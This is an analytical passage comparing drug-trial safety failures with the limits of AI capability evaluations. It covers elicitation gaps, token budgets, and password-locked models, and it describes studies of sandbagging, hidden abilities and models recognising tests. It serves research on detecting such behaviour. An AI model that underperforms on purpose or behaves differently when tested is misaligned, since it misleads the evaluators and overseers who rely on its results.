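In the table, the 50 mg group exceeded all earlier groups only in the total amount taken. The fifth dose brought that total to 250 mg, compared with a previous maximum of 200 mg. ANSM's experts concluded that only the cumulative dose could account for the symptoms, which appeared "as if something gave way". At doses above 2.5 mg, the drug still blocked over 90% of its target enzyme after 72 hours, when it had almost disappeared from the blood. If it stayed bound to something else in the brain for as long, each dose could add to the damage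 while the blood level hardly changed.

Nobody has established what that something is. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that US and European regulators attributed the injuries to off-target toxicity specific to this drug, meaning harm from its action on a target other than FAAH. Hundreds of people have taken other FAAH inhibitors with no similar events. Rocha and colleagues, writing after the regulators reached their view, still call the injuries "fundamentally unexplained".

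Each new daily-dose group had taken a higher total dose than the one before, 25, 50, 100 and then 200 mg over 10 days, and none had come to serious harm. A record total was therefore a normal result of increasing the dose, not a warning sign that the clinic overlooked.

Other possible signs are just as hard to judge. One volunteer in six reported an adverse effect at 2.5 mg a day, one in six at 5 mg, three in six at 10 mg and four in six at 20 mg, compared with none of the ten on placebo. Almost all these effects were mild, however. Two people at 10 mg briefly had blurred vision, but nobody at 20 mg did.

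The animal studies can be interpreted in more than one way. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a 2026 review, reports poor coordination and weakness in animals even at doses below the toxic level. The French experts found brain damage in three rodents on very high doses, but did not think it should have prevented human trials. They warned that after such an accident, anyone who searches a large file of animal results is likely to find a result that seems to fit it.

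### Would the 2017 guideline have prevented it?

The EMA now says that earlier single doses should have covered the peak blood level and total exposure (AUC) expected from repeated doses. The 50 mg step would have met this standard. Treating one volunteer a day before the rest would not have helped either, since Rocha and colleagues date the first symptoms to five to seven days after the first dose.

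The clinic started the 50 mg group before the drug-level results from the 20 mg group were ready, so it had results only up to 10 mg. The French experts criticised this, and the current guideline calls for a review of the preceding dose group before the next one starts. But the missing results would have been reassuring, because the AUC at 20 mg was 2.1 times the AUC at 10 mg, about what doubling the dose should produce.

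A limit based on the drug's effect on the enzyme FAAH would have been more useful. The researchers had measured the enzyme's activity alongside the drug level. Animal results had suggested that a person would need 10 to 40 mg to block FAAH completely, but in the volunteers 5 mg was almost enough. Under the current guideline's reasoning, the sponsor would have needed a special justification to go to 50 mg.

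The size of the last dose increase was also questionable. Most earlier increases had doubled the daily dose, but this one multiplied it by 2.5. The X-56A flutter team, by contrast, halved its speed steps as it approached the predicted danger. Smaller dose increases might have caused a milder injury, or none before the trial ended, but it is impossible to tell because the threshold is unknown.

Stricter stopping rules could have prevented the sixth dose. The Rennes plan called for the trial to end if four of the eight volunteers in a group had severe reactions, whereas the EMA now requires dosing to stop after one serious reaction. But even the stricter rule depends on someone recognising that the drug may be responsible, and the clinic initially did not.

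### Fialuridine

In 1993, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health were treating 15 patients with fialuridine, a drug for chronic hepatitis B. In the thirteenth week, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. The doctors stopped the drug for everyone, but some patients continued to get worse. Seven had severe toxicity. Five of them died, and the other two survived after liver transplants.

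Fialuridine interferes with the virus because it resembles one of the building blocks of DNA. Human cells also built the drug into the DNA of their mitochondria, the structures that supply them with energy. The damage accumulated over weeks, but the drug level in the blood could look much the same from one dose to the next. Animal studies had not revealed the danger.

An observation period would have protected five men in London, but the same period would have been useless here because the harm took weeks to appear. AI evaluations face a similar difficulty when a capability is discovered months after a test, though for different reasons.

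Drug levels give good warning when doctors already know which levels are harmful. Long experience has shown at what level lithium becomes toxic, so people who take it for bipolar disorder have regular blood tests, and their doctors can lower the dose in time. In a first-in-human trial, blood tests can measure the drug just as well, but nobody yet knows which levels harm people.

### How drug levels score on the six conditions

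1. *Someone can measure the sign at the present step.* Drug levels meet this condition. Laboratories could measure BIA 10-2474 at doses far below the one that did harm. The results take time, however, and a blood sample does not show how much of the drug is in the brain.

2. *The sign changes early enough to act.* They meet this only in part. When harm follows the drug level and develops gradually, researchers can withhold the next dose. TGN1412 gave them no time, and with fialuridine they stopped the drug too late for some patients.

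3. *A tested theory or a record ties the sign to the harm.* New drugs often fail this condition. Exposure predicts harm well for lithium, but it did not for any of the three drugs here. Records accumulate slowly because, as *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* notes, serious reactions in healthy volunteers are rare. That is reassuring about the trials in general, but it leaves researchers with few cases from which to learn what exposure looks like before an injury.

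4. *Testers know the value at which harm begins.* For a new drug they have only an estimate from animals, which may be wrong for people. Doses that earlier volunteers tolerated provide a better limit, but only for harm of the same kind over the same period. A single 100 mg dose said little about five daily doses of 50 mg.

5. *The reading still holds after the test.* It mostly does. The drug itself stays the same, and researchers can study the things that alter exposure. Food, for example, lowered exposure to BIA 10-2474 by about 15%. The reading is less reliable for people with other illnesses or medicines, and for treatment that goes on longer than the trial did.

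6. *The reading does not depend on the tester's skill or on how the thing tested responds to being tested.* Drug levels largely meet this condition. Staff can miss the peak if they take samples at the wrong times, and laboratory methods can fail, as one did when researchers tried to measure enzyme activity in the Rennes volunteers on daily doses. But volunteers cannot lower the concentration of a drug in their blood because they know that someone is measuring it.

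## How can an AI capability exist without showing in an evaluation?

An AI model's score depends on how the testers use the model as well as on the model itself, so two competent teams can report very different scores for the same model on the same tasks. Drug concentrations measured from the same blood sample, by contrast, should be nearly the same at any competent laboratory.

### What a score depends on

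A score has four inputs:

S(m, t, e, b)

S is the chance that the model m, which is one particular set of weights, solves the task t. The elicitation method e includes the prompt, any worked examples, the tools and the scaffolding. The budget b covers how much text the model may process and how many attempts it has.

Before a go-ahead decision, a developer would like to know the highest score that anyone could reach with the model:

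C(m, t) = the maximum of S(m, t, e, b) over every usable method e and budget b

An evaluation covers only a few methods and budgets, so its best score is a lower bound on the model's capability, C. To get an upper bound by testing, testers would have to try every prompt, tool and scaffold, including those that nobody has invented yet.

A model that fails an evaluation may still have the capability, because the failure shows only that the methods tried did not elicit it. A success proves that the model has the capability, provided it could not have succeeded by luck or a shortcut.

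Barnett and Thiergart argue that more thorough testing cannot rule out a missed capability, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance. A model can also learn from material in its prompt, so one that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task in an evaluation might pick up the missing skills from a manual that a user pastes in.

An evaluation that misses some capabilities can still be enough to judge whether criminals could misuse a model, because evaluators only need to find what the criminals could find. Evaluators can have an advantage, since they may be able to use a version without safety training and fine-tune it for the dangerous task. They lose this advantage if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, and they may never have had it over a state with large resources. Such an evaluation is not enough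 for a model that pursues harmful ends by itself, because the model might use abilities that no evaluator has found.

OpenAI accepts that an evaluation can understate a model's capabilities. Its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

### GPT-4 Turbo on a security benchmark

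The GPT-4 Turbo case that Barnett and Thiergart cite comes from CyberSecEval 2, a standard set of computer security tests (a benchmark) that Meta released in 2024. Some of the tasks involve buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data to a section of memory than fits there, and an attacker uses the excess data to change what the program does. Meta's researchers gave each model the source code of a small program and asked for an input that would make the program print a certain score. The prompt did not mention any flaw, and the model had to reply with only the input and no reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on these tasks.

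Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought this was an unrealistic way to test for the skill, since a human researcher would form a guess, try it and correct it. They built a scaffold called Naptime, which gave the model room to reason and up to 16 steps in which to browse the code, run small scripts and watch the program in a debugger. It also checked each solution automatically. They then compared Meta's original prompt with Naptime:

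| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |

With the original prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo look equally weak, even after 20 attempts. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo solves everything, while GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly improves. The original test did not reveal GPT-4 Turbo's ability or the gap between the two models.

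More attempts could not have made up for the poor prompt. Every success with the original prompt earned only half marks, which a model could get with an input whose length fell within a certain four-byte range. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo hit that range more often only because their answers varied more.

The same study shows why a lower bound is only as reliable as the test that produced it. In another group of tasks, the model had to crash a program, but Glazunov and Brand found that some programs had an unintended, much easier way to crash. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 76% to 55%.

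The low score harmed nobody. Glazunov and Brand judged that these models still needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* likewise says that the model was not dangerous, but that the evaluation could not have ruled out that it was. The essay also discusses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, elicited much better performance from it than Anthropic had, and the improvement over the previous Sonnet model was tiny compared with that gap.

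### Prompts and worked examples

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far. If the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, the model writes down intermediate results and can use them in later steps. Worked examples in the prompt help in a similar way by giving the model a method and an answer format to follow.

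A small change to a prompt can greatly raise a model's evaluation score. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26% after 20 attempts with Naptime. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence to the prompt telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it, the score rose to as much as 72%.

### More computation per answer

An agent is a model that works in many steps with tools. It uses tokens as it reads files, tries commands and corrects mistakes. Evaluators limit the tokens to control costs. If a run hits the limit before the model finishes, it counts as a failure, even if the model was making progress.

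The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much these token limits affect tests of frontier models. According to its July 2026 paper *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on one that would take an hour, and billions on one that would take weeks. Any fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One AISI test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

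The token budget can greatly affect a released model's measured ability. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, here meaning the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon on security tasks was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. AISI used the lower limit in its regular tracking and acknowledged that this understates what models can do. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

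An attacker could afford these budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Evaluators pay much more because they have to run many tasks many times. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no particular technical sophistication from the operator.

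The gain varies a great deal by subject. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five benchmarks with far larger budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly, counting the best one. The gains below are in percentage points, or in the benchmark's own points for the larger budget on HealthBench:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget and new budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
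|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

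The two kinds of gain overlap, so they cannot be added together. They are also averages, and the gains differ widely between models. For FrontierMath, the spread is nearly as large as the average gain, and the sample had only 12 problems. Still, a developer who looked only at the software results would wrongly conclude that the usual budget is enough for mathematics too.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a task in 2% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it fails n times in a row is

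(1 − 0.02)^n = 0.98^n

If a model succeeds on 2% of independent attempts at a task, an evaluator who tries the task ten times will miss the ability 82% of the time. An evaluator who tries it 200 times with the same model will see at least one success 98% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success requires 149 attempts.

The same calculation can also be used in reverse, to estimate the success rate from a run of failures. After ten failures in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 26%, but only for the prompt, tools and budget per attempt used in the test. GPT-4 Turbo's scores with Meta's prompt would have given a reassuringly low bound, which would not have held when the model was run with Naptime.

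An attacker can use a rare success only if they can recognise it. This is easy for a software exploit, because the program either crashes or does not. For a laboratory procedure, checking 200 suggestions could take years. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much checking matters on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions raised the model's score by 25 percentage points when they told it whether each answer was correct, but by only 9 when they did not.

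Real attempts are not fully independent either, since a model may make the same mistake every time. In that case, 200 attempts provide less evidence than the formula implies, and changing the prompt may reveal more than repeating it.

### Scaffolding and tools

A scaffold can keep notes for the model and return error messages so that the model can correct itself. Tools supply what the model lacks, such as recent facts from a search engine or exact arithmetic from a Python interpreter.

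*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* compared three scaffolds on general assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. The largest difference was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools, which may explain part of the difference. The study cites an earlier comparison in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 33% of a set of real software bugs with limited elicitation and 62.2% with more.

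### What the gains are worth in training compute

A rise of 10 percentage points on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a rise of 10 points on a coding test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the computation used to train the model. C′ is the computation it would have taken to train a model that performs equally well without the technique. A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much on that benchmark as training with five times the computation.

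For example, researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The result, Toolformer, did better than the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests is more than 20. These are some of the other estimates:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra cost |
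|---|---|---|
| A few worked examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | a longer prompt |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | about 10 times the running cost |
| An agent scaffold called LATS | over 10 on a coding benchmark | about 80 times the running cost |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a second model | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 200 times the running cost |
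| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | about 10% of the training cost |

Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments. They could often calculate only a minimum, and they have little confidence in any single figure. A gain of 20 on one benchmark does not make a model 20 times better trained in general, because larger training runs improve many abilities and most of these techniques improve only a few. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites a range of 5 to 20 times as typical.

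Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They estimated that GPT-4's training compute cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Many people could therefore afford to improve a frontier model, even though only a few companies can afford to train one.

Unlike a new prompt, a larger budget or a better scaffold, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. If a model that failed an evaluation later succeeds with the same weights, the ability was already within reach when the evaluators tested it. Success only after further training does not show whether the earlier model could do the task.

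### Does reinforcement learning reveal abilities or create them?

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and it works well. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), it raised the accuracy of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from a difficult school mathematics competition. Researchers disagree about whether such training makes a model more likely to use methods it already had or gives it new ones.

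*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models by giving both many attempts at each problem. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

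Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the models find correct solutions more reliably but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, extended that range, with the new ability coming from the stronger model.

A base model could also have guessed some correct answers. To check, the researchers read its reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

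Later experiments partly support this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports 29 school mathematics problems that a base model got wrong on its standard attempt but answered correctly after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each. But it solved them in about a quarter of single attempts, so this is weak evidence about truly rare abilities. In the same study, 2,000 further steps of training raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the paper counts as a real but modest improvement in reasoning.

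Zhang and colleagues traced the improvement to particular words. They let the base model write a solution, but wherever the base model and the trained model preferred different next tokens, they inserted the trained model's choice. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin its answer with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% alone.

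The base model could evidently do most of the work but lacked a few decisions about direction. An evaluator might have found the opening word by chance. The other decisions would have been much harder to find, because the trained model had to supply them. Using the base model's own first choice at the same points removed most of the additional benefit.

Researchers have also tried to get the same results without training. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a sampling method that strongly favours the answers a base model is already likely to give. It cites results in which the method matched or beat reinforcement learning on some mathematics and science benchmarks. The method brought no consistent gain when Zhang and colleagues tried it on their harder competition problems.

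### Evidence that training creates abilities

The opposing evidence comes mostly from tasks that combine several skills. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues taught models to carry out simple operations separately, but never showed them how to apply one operation to the result of another. The models then learned to do this through reinforcement learning. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports something similar for a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning alone, models could handle puzzles with more numbers, as well as forms of solution that had not come up in training.

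*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by joining two problems together, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The training helped, but these scores are averages over eight attempts, so the weaker model might still have solved the same problems if given several hundred attempts.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that training on the parts of a task can make the whole task possible, which would help reconcile the two views. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It completes all ten in 0.5^10 of its attempts, or about one in 1,000. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90% without teaching the model any new steps, it completes the whole task in 0.9^10 of its attempts, or about 35%.

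Models do not always learn on their own to combine the skills they have. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain problems together only if fine-tuning had first included some two-part examples. Without those examples, the model did not improve, even though it had all the separate skills. *Select and Improve* notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

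Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question has no general answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. Qu distinguishes three situations:

- *Amplification.* The model can carry out each step and sometimes completes the whole task. Reinforcement learning makes these successes more frequent.
- *Composition-limited.* The model can carry out the steps but almost never puts them together. Reinforcement learning may teach it to, provided that it succeeds often enough in training to earn some rewards.
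- *Acquisition-limited.* The model lacks some of the steps and probably needs new training material first.

Qu tested the idea on artificial tasks with three small models. Some models that had mastered every step failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A modest amount of training on combined tasks changed that. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar position as the current consensus. Most of these experiments used small models and far less training than a frontier developer would use, and Yue and colleagues expect that longer training or more interaction with an environment might produce new abilities.

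### Was the hazard there to be seen?

When a model fails a test and passes it only after more training, whether an evaluator could have caught the hazard earlier depends on what the training did. If it amplified an ability the model already had, more attempts at the test might have exposed that ability. If it added a missing skill, no test of the earlier model could have revealed the hazard, just as no flight test can reveal the effect of a balance weight added to the elevator afterwards.

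When a model has the skills a task requires but does not combine them, an evaluator can observe each skill and still not know whether further training will teach the model to combine them. Rare successes on the whole task might help predict this, but that is a separate question from what the model can do today.

A model can have an ability that succeeds too rarely for evaluators to observe. Qu points out that a finite number of attempts cannot distinguish an impossible success from a very unlikely one. If a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts on average, evaluators would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success. At the $10 per run that AISI paid for its long security tasks, that would cost $3 million for a single task. Reinforcement learning could later make the same success common, and evaluators could not reasonably have predicted this from the score.

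### Has the gap shrunk?

There is a good argument that recent models have fewer hidden abilities than older ones did. In 2023, outsiders could add step-by-step reasoning and tool use to a model whose developer had not trained it for them. Developers now train models extensively to reason, use tools and complete long software tasks. The harder a developer has worked to bring out an ability, the less an outsider should be able to gain from a better prompt. Barnett and Thiergart also expected that future models might rely less on scaffolding, though they considered this very uncertain.

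METR (2026) found some support for this when it compared the fairly simple scaffolds it usually uses with commercial ones, which critics had suggested would do much better. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do significantly better with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, than with METR's scaffold, and neither did GPT-5 with Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. When METR resampled its data to allow for chance, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result. However, both products are designed mainly for work alongside a person, and METR's tests ran without one.

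AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones, so an evaluation with a fixed token budget misses more of what they can do. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated time horizon on security tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The past year's progress also looks about 60% faster at the higher budget. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* found that, among Anthropic's models, the most capable one gained the most from scaffolding on the harder tasks, contrary to the prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, however, varied by only 6 points across scaffolds.

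These results are compatible because METR compared scaffolds on software tasks, for which developers train their models intensively, while AISI gave models more computation on security tasks. The part of the gap due to scaffolding may well have shrunk for software work while the part due to computation has grown for security work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so evaluators may also find it harder to measure the gap.

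The argument from training is weakest for the abilities that worry evaluators most. Developers have strong commercial reasons to train a model to repair software and none to train it to plan an attack with a pathogen, so its performance at planning an attack could be much further from its best. Anyone who holds the weights could try to train it further for that task, and if the 2023 cost estimates are still roughly right, they could do so for a small fraction of what the developer spent.

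## How much does a result of "not capable" prove?

When a model fails a capability evaluation, the result is worth only as much as the testers' ability to find what is there. Suppose a developer thinks before the test that there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the model then fails. If the testers would find such an ability 95% of the time, the chance that the model has it falls to about 1%. If they would find it only half the time, the chance falls to about 11%. The calculation is

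P = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

where p is the chance before the test, d is the testers' detection rate and P is the chance after the model has failed. It assumes that a model without the ability always fails.

Nobody can work out d from ordinary evaluations, since nobody has a list of the abilities that testers missed. Airport managers have a similar problem with baggage screeners, but they can hide dummy weapons in some bags and count how many the screeners find. AI researchers can likewise hide an ability in a model and check whether testers find it.

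### Models locked with a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to answer like a much weaker model when it did not. In the coding experiments, a model with 7 billion weights imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password. They knew what full recovery would look like because they could enter the password and see.

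An ability is called hidden if some reasonable prompt would bring it out but the testers do not know that prompt. Asking the model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability the prompt is meant to reveal.

Fine-tuning on correct solutions worked best. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred solutions, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one group of problems usually unlocked the others too, even when each group had its own password. Training on a subject the researchers had never locked recovered much less performance.

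The solutions had to be good for this training to bring out the model's full ability. When the researchers used solutions from a mediocre model, performance rose above that model's own level but often stayed well below the level reached with the password, however many solutions they added. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens some real evaluations. For example, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. If the new model was much better than the old one, this training might have brought out only part of its additional ability. The same problem will arise whenever a model becomes better at a task than any person who could demonstrate it.

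Testers who cannot produce good solutions can still use reinforcement learning if they can recognise them. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in finding mistakes in code, provided that the locked model sometimes succeeded by itself. Training worked much less well in mathematics, because the weak model that the locked model imitated hardly ever found a correct answer, which left little to reward. A model that produced random text did not improve at all.

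Hofstätter and colleagues adopted the design in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They locked one model with a password and trained another with a method called circuit breaking, so they could try elicitation on abilities hidden in two different ways. Taylor, Black and colleagues report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that a few training examples recovered password-locked abilities in Hofstätter's study too, as did training a model to stop refusing requests.

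### A blind test with five models

The researchers in these experiments knew that an ability was there, but an evaluator with a new model doesn't know this. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore ran a blind test. One team prepared five models, two of which had a password-locked ability. A second team had to identify which models were performing below their ability, and on which tests. It had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, then 80 more in which it could also train them.

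These were the probabilities that the second team gave for each model:

| Model | Was an ability hidden? | Probability given without training | Probability given with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | yes, on security tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | no | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | no | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | no | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the testers classified one of the five models correctly. The only model they recommended deploying was Cedar, one of the two they should have caught. With training, they classified two correctly. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the testers probably exaggerated their probabilities, but they also ranked the models in the wrong order.

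The testers had relied mostly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts, and neither helped much. Some prompts raised the innocent models' scores as much as Cedar's, and a few of these prompts had nothing to do with the task. The first team had also given two of the innocent models odd habits as decoys, such as switching languages in the middle of an argument.

Yew had no odd habits. It was a copy of a small open model with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look larger than it was. The testers had the original for comparison, but they expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size. When Yew repeated a command that had already failed, they mistakenly took this as a sign that it was holding back. Evaluators who expect a certain level of performance could mistake a weak model for one that is holding back, or the reverse.

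Fine-tuning on a single correct solution changed the testers' minds about Cedar because it raised the model's scores above the level that the password gave. The testers ran out of time before they could try it on the security tasks, where it would have revealed Oak's hidden ability. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so the training had brought out or added something beyond the ability that the first team had hidden. Baobab, in which the team had hidden nothing, gained 10 points on a set of science questions.

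An improvement after training is therefore poor evidence that a model was underperforming on purpose. This matters a great deal for catching a deceptive model but less for deciding whether to go ahead, because a developer who wants to know what a model can do needs the higher score, whatever made the first one low. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now, even though they cannot yet detect underperformance reliably.

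Other methods did worse. Training Cedar on one kind of task improved it on most of the others, but this did not work for Oak, whose gap was confined to a single kind of task. Training the models to stop refusing requests, which had worked in earlier studies, did not raise their scores and often lowered them. Taylor and colleagues note that the earlier training material was much closer to the tests. Detectors that read a model's internal activity flagged Cedar correctly, but they also reacted to another decoy habit, the overuse of double negatives, and the testers did not trust them enough to rely on them.

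How much a result of "not capable" proves depends largely on how hard someone has tried to hide the ability. In a practice game with five simpler models, the testers spent 40 person-hours looking for two hidden abilities. They found one by reading the models' answers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms.

The final game is weak evidence of how often the successful method would work in general. The method worked on both models with hidden abilities, but a method that worked on only 22% of such models would also succeed on both about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Both models also came from the same original model, Llama 3.3 70B. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot give statistical guarantees.

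Good testing practice makes a result of "not capable" more informative. Under AISI's elicitation protocol, researchers should set a proper baseline, run a pilot study, fix gross failures before they measure anything, and record both the techniques that worked and those that didn't. These steps should raise the detection rate, but to measure that rate, a developer would have to put some locked models through the same procedure as the real one, ideally without telling the testers.

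### Why a planted gap may mislead

Researchers plant gaps because they know of few natural ones, but planted gaps may be easier to close. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained their models to be especially good at each task and then locked them, so the hidden skill may have been easier to elicit than an undiscovered skill would be. The lock can also be a simple rule, whereas a natural gap may depend on the context in complicated ways.

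One experiment tested part of this worry on very small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models locked from the beginning of training needed two to four times as many examples as those locked only afterwards to recover to the same level. They still recovered with a small number of examples, but this was a toy task.

A planted gap may also be harder to close than a natural one. The first team in the blind test trained underperformance directly into its models, so the models did not need to reason about it. A model that decided by itself to do badly might have to work out when and how, and could leave traces of that in its written reasoning. Many natural gaps, such as GPT-4 Turbo's low score on Meta's security tasks, do not involve concealment.

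Success with the early locked models may have made elicitation look easier than it is. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built models that resist elicitation better (*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*). They argue that recovering an ability that is easy to elicit is weak evidence about how well elicitation works on more capable models.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for signs inside the model instead. They told four open models to answer questions correctly in one condition and gave them a reason to answer wrongly in the other. When the models answered wrongly on purpose, parts of the network that normally varied together did so less. Switching off the parts that had changed most recovered some of the lost performance, and it lowered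 performance by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were answering honestly. However, the researchers found those parts by comparing answers they knew were honest with answers they knew were not. An evaluator who suspects a model of hiding a capability may not have any answers known to be honest to use in that comparison.

Locked models also do not show what a model might do after release with new tools or extensive further training. They test only whether elicitation can find an ability that a prompt could already bring out.

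### When a model recognises a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and kept emissions low during it. The testers' instruments worked properly, but the readings did not match the cars' emissions on the road. A wing or a drug cannot recognise a test and behave differently during it, but an AI model might, even if no one programmed it to.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In strategic underperformance, the model does badly on purpose. Niyigaba and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary failure, in which the model lacks the ability or does not manage to use it, and from refusal, in which it declines a request for safety reasons. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are separate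 things that researchers need to measure separately.

Models now commonly recognise tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that frontier models perform well above chance when asked to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. Some of this recognition may be fairly superficial. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 37 open-weight models in which detection largely followed the format of the test.

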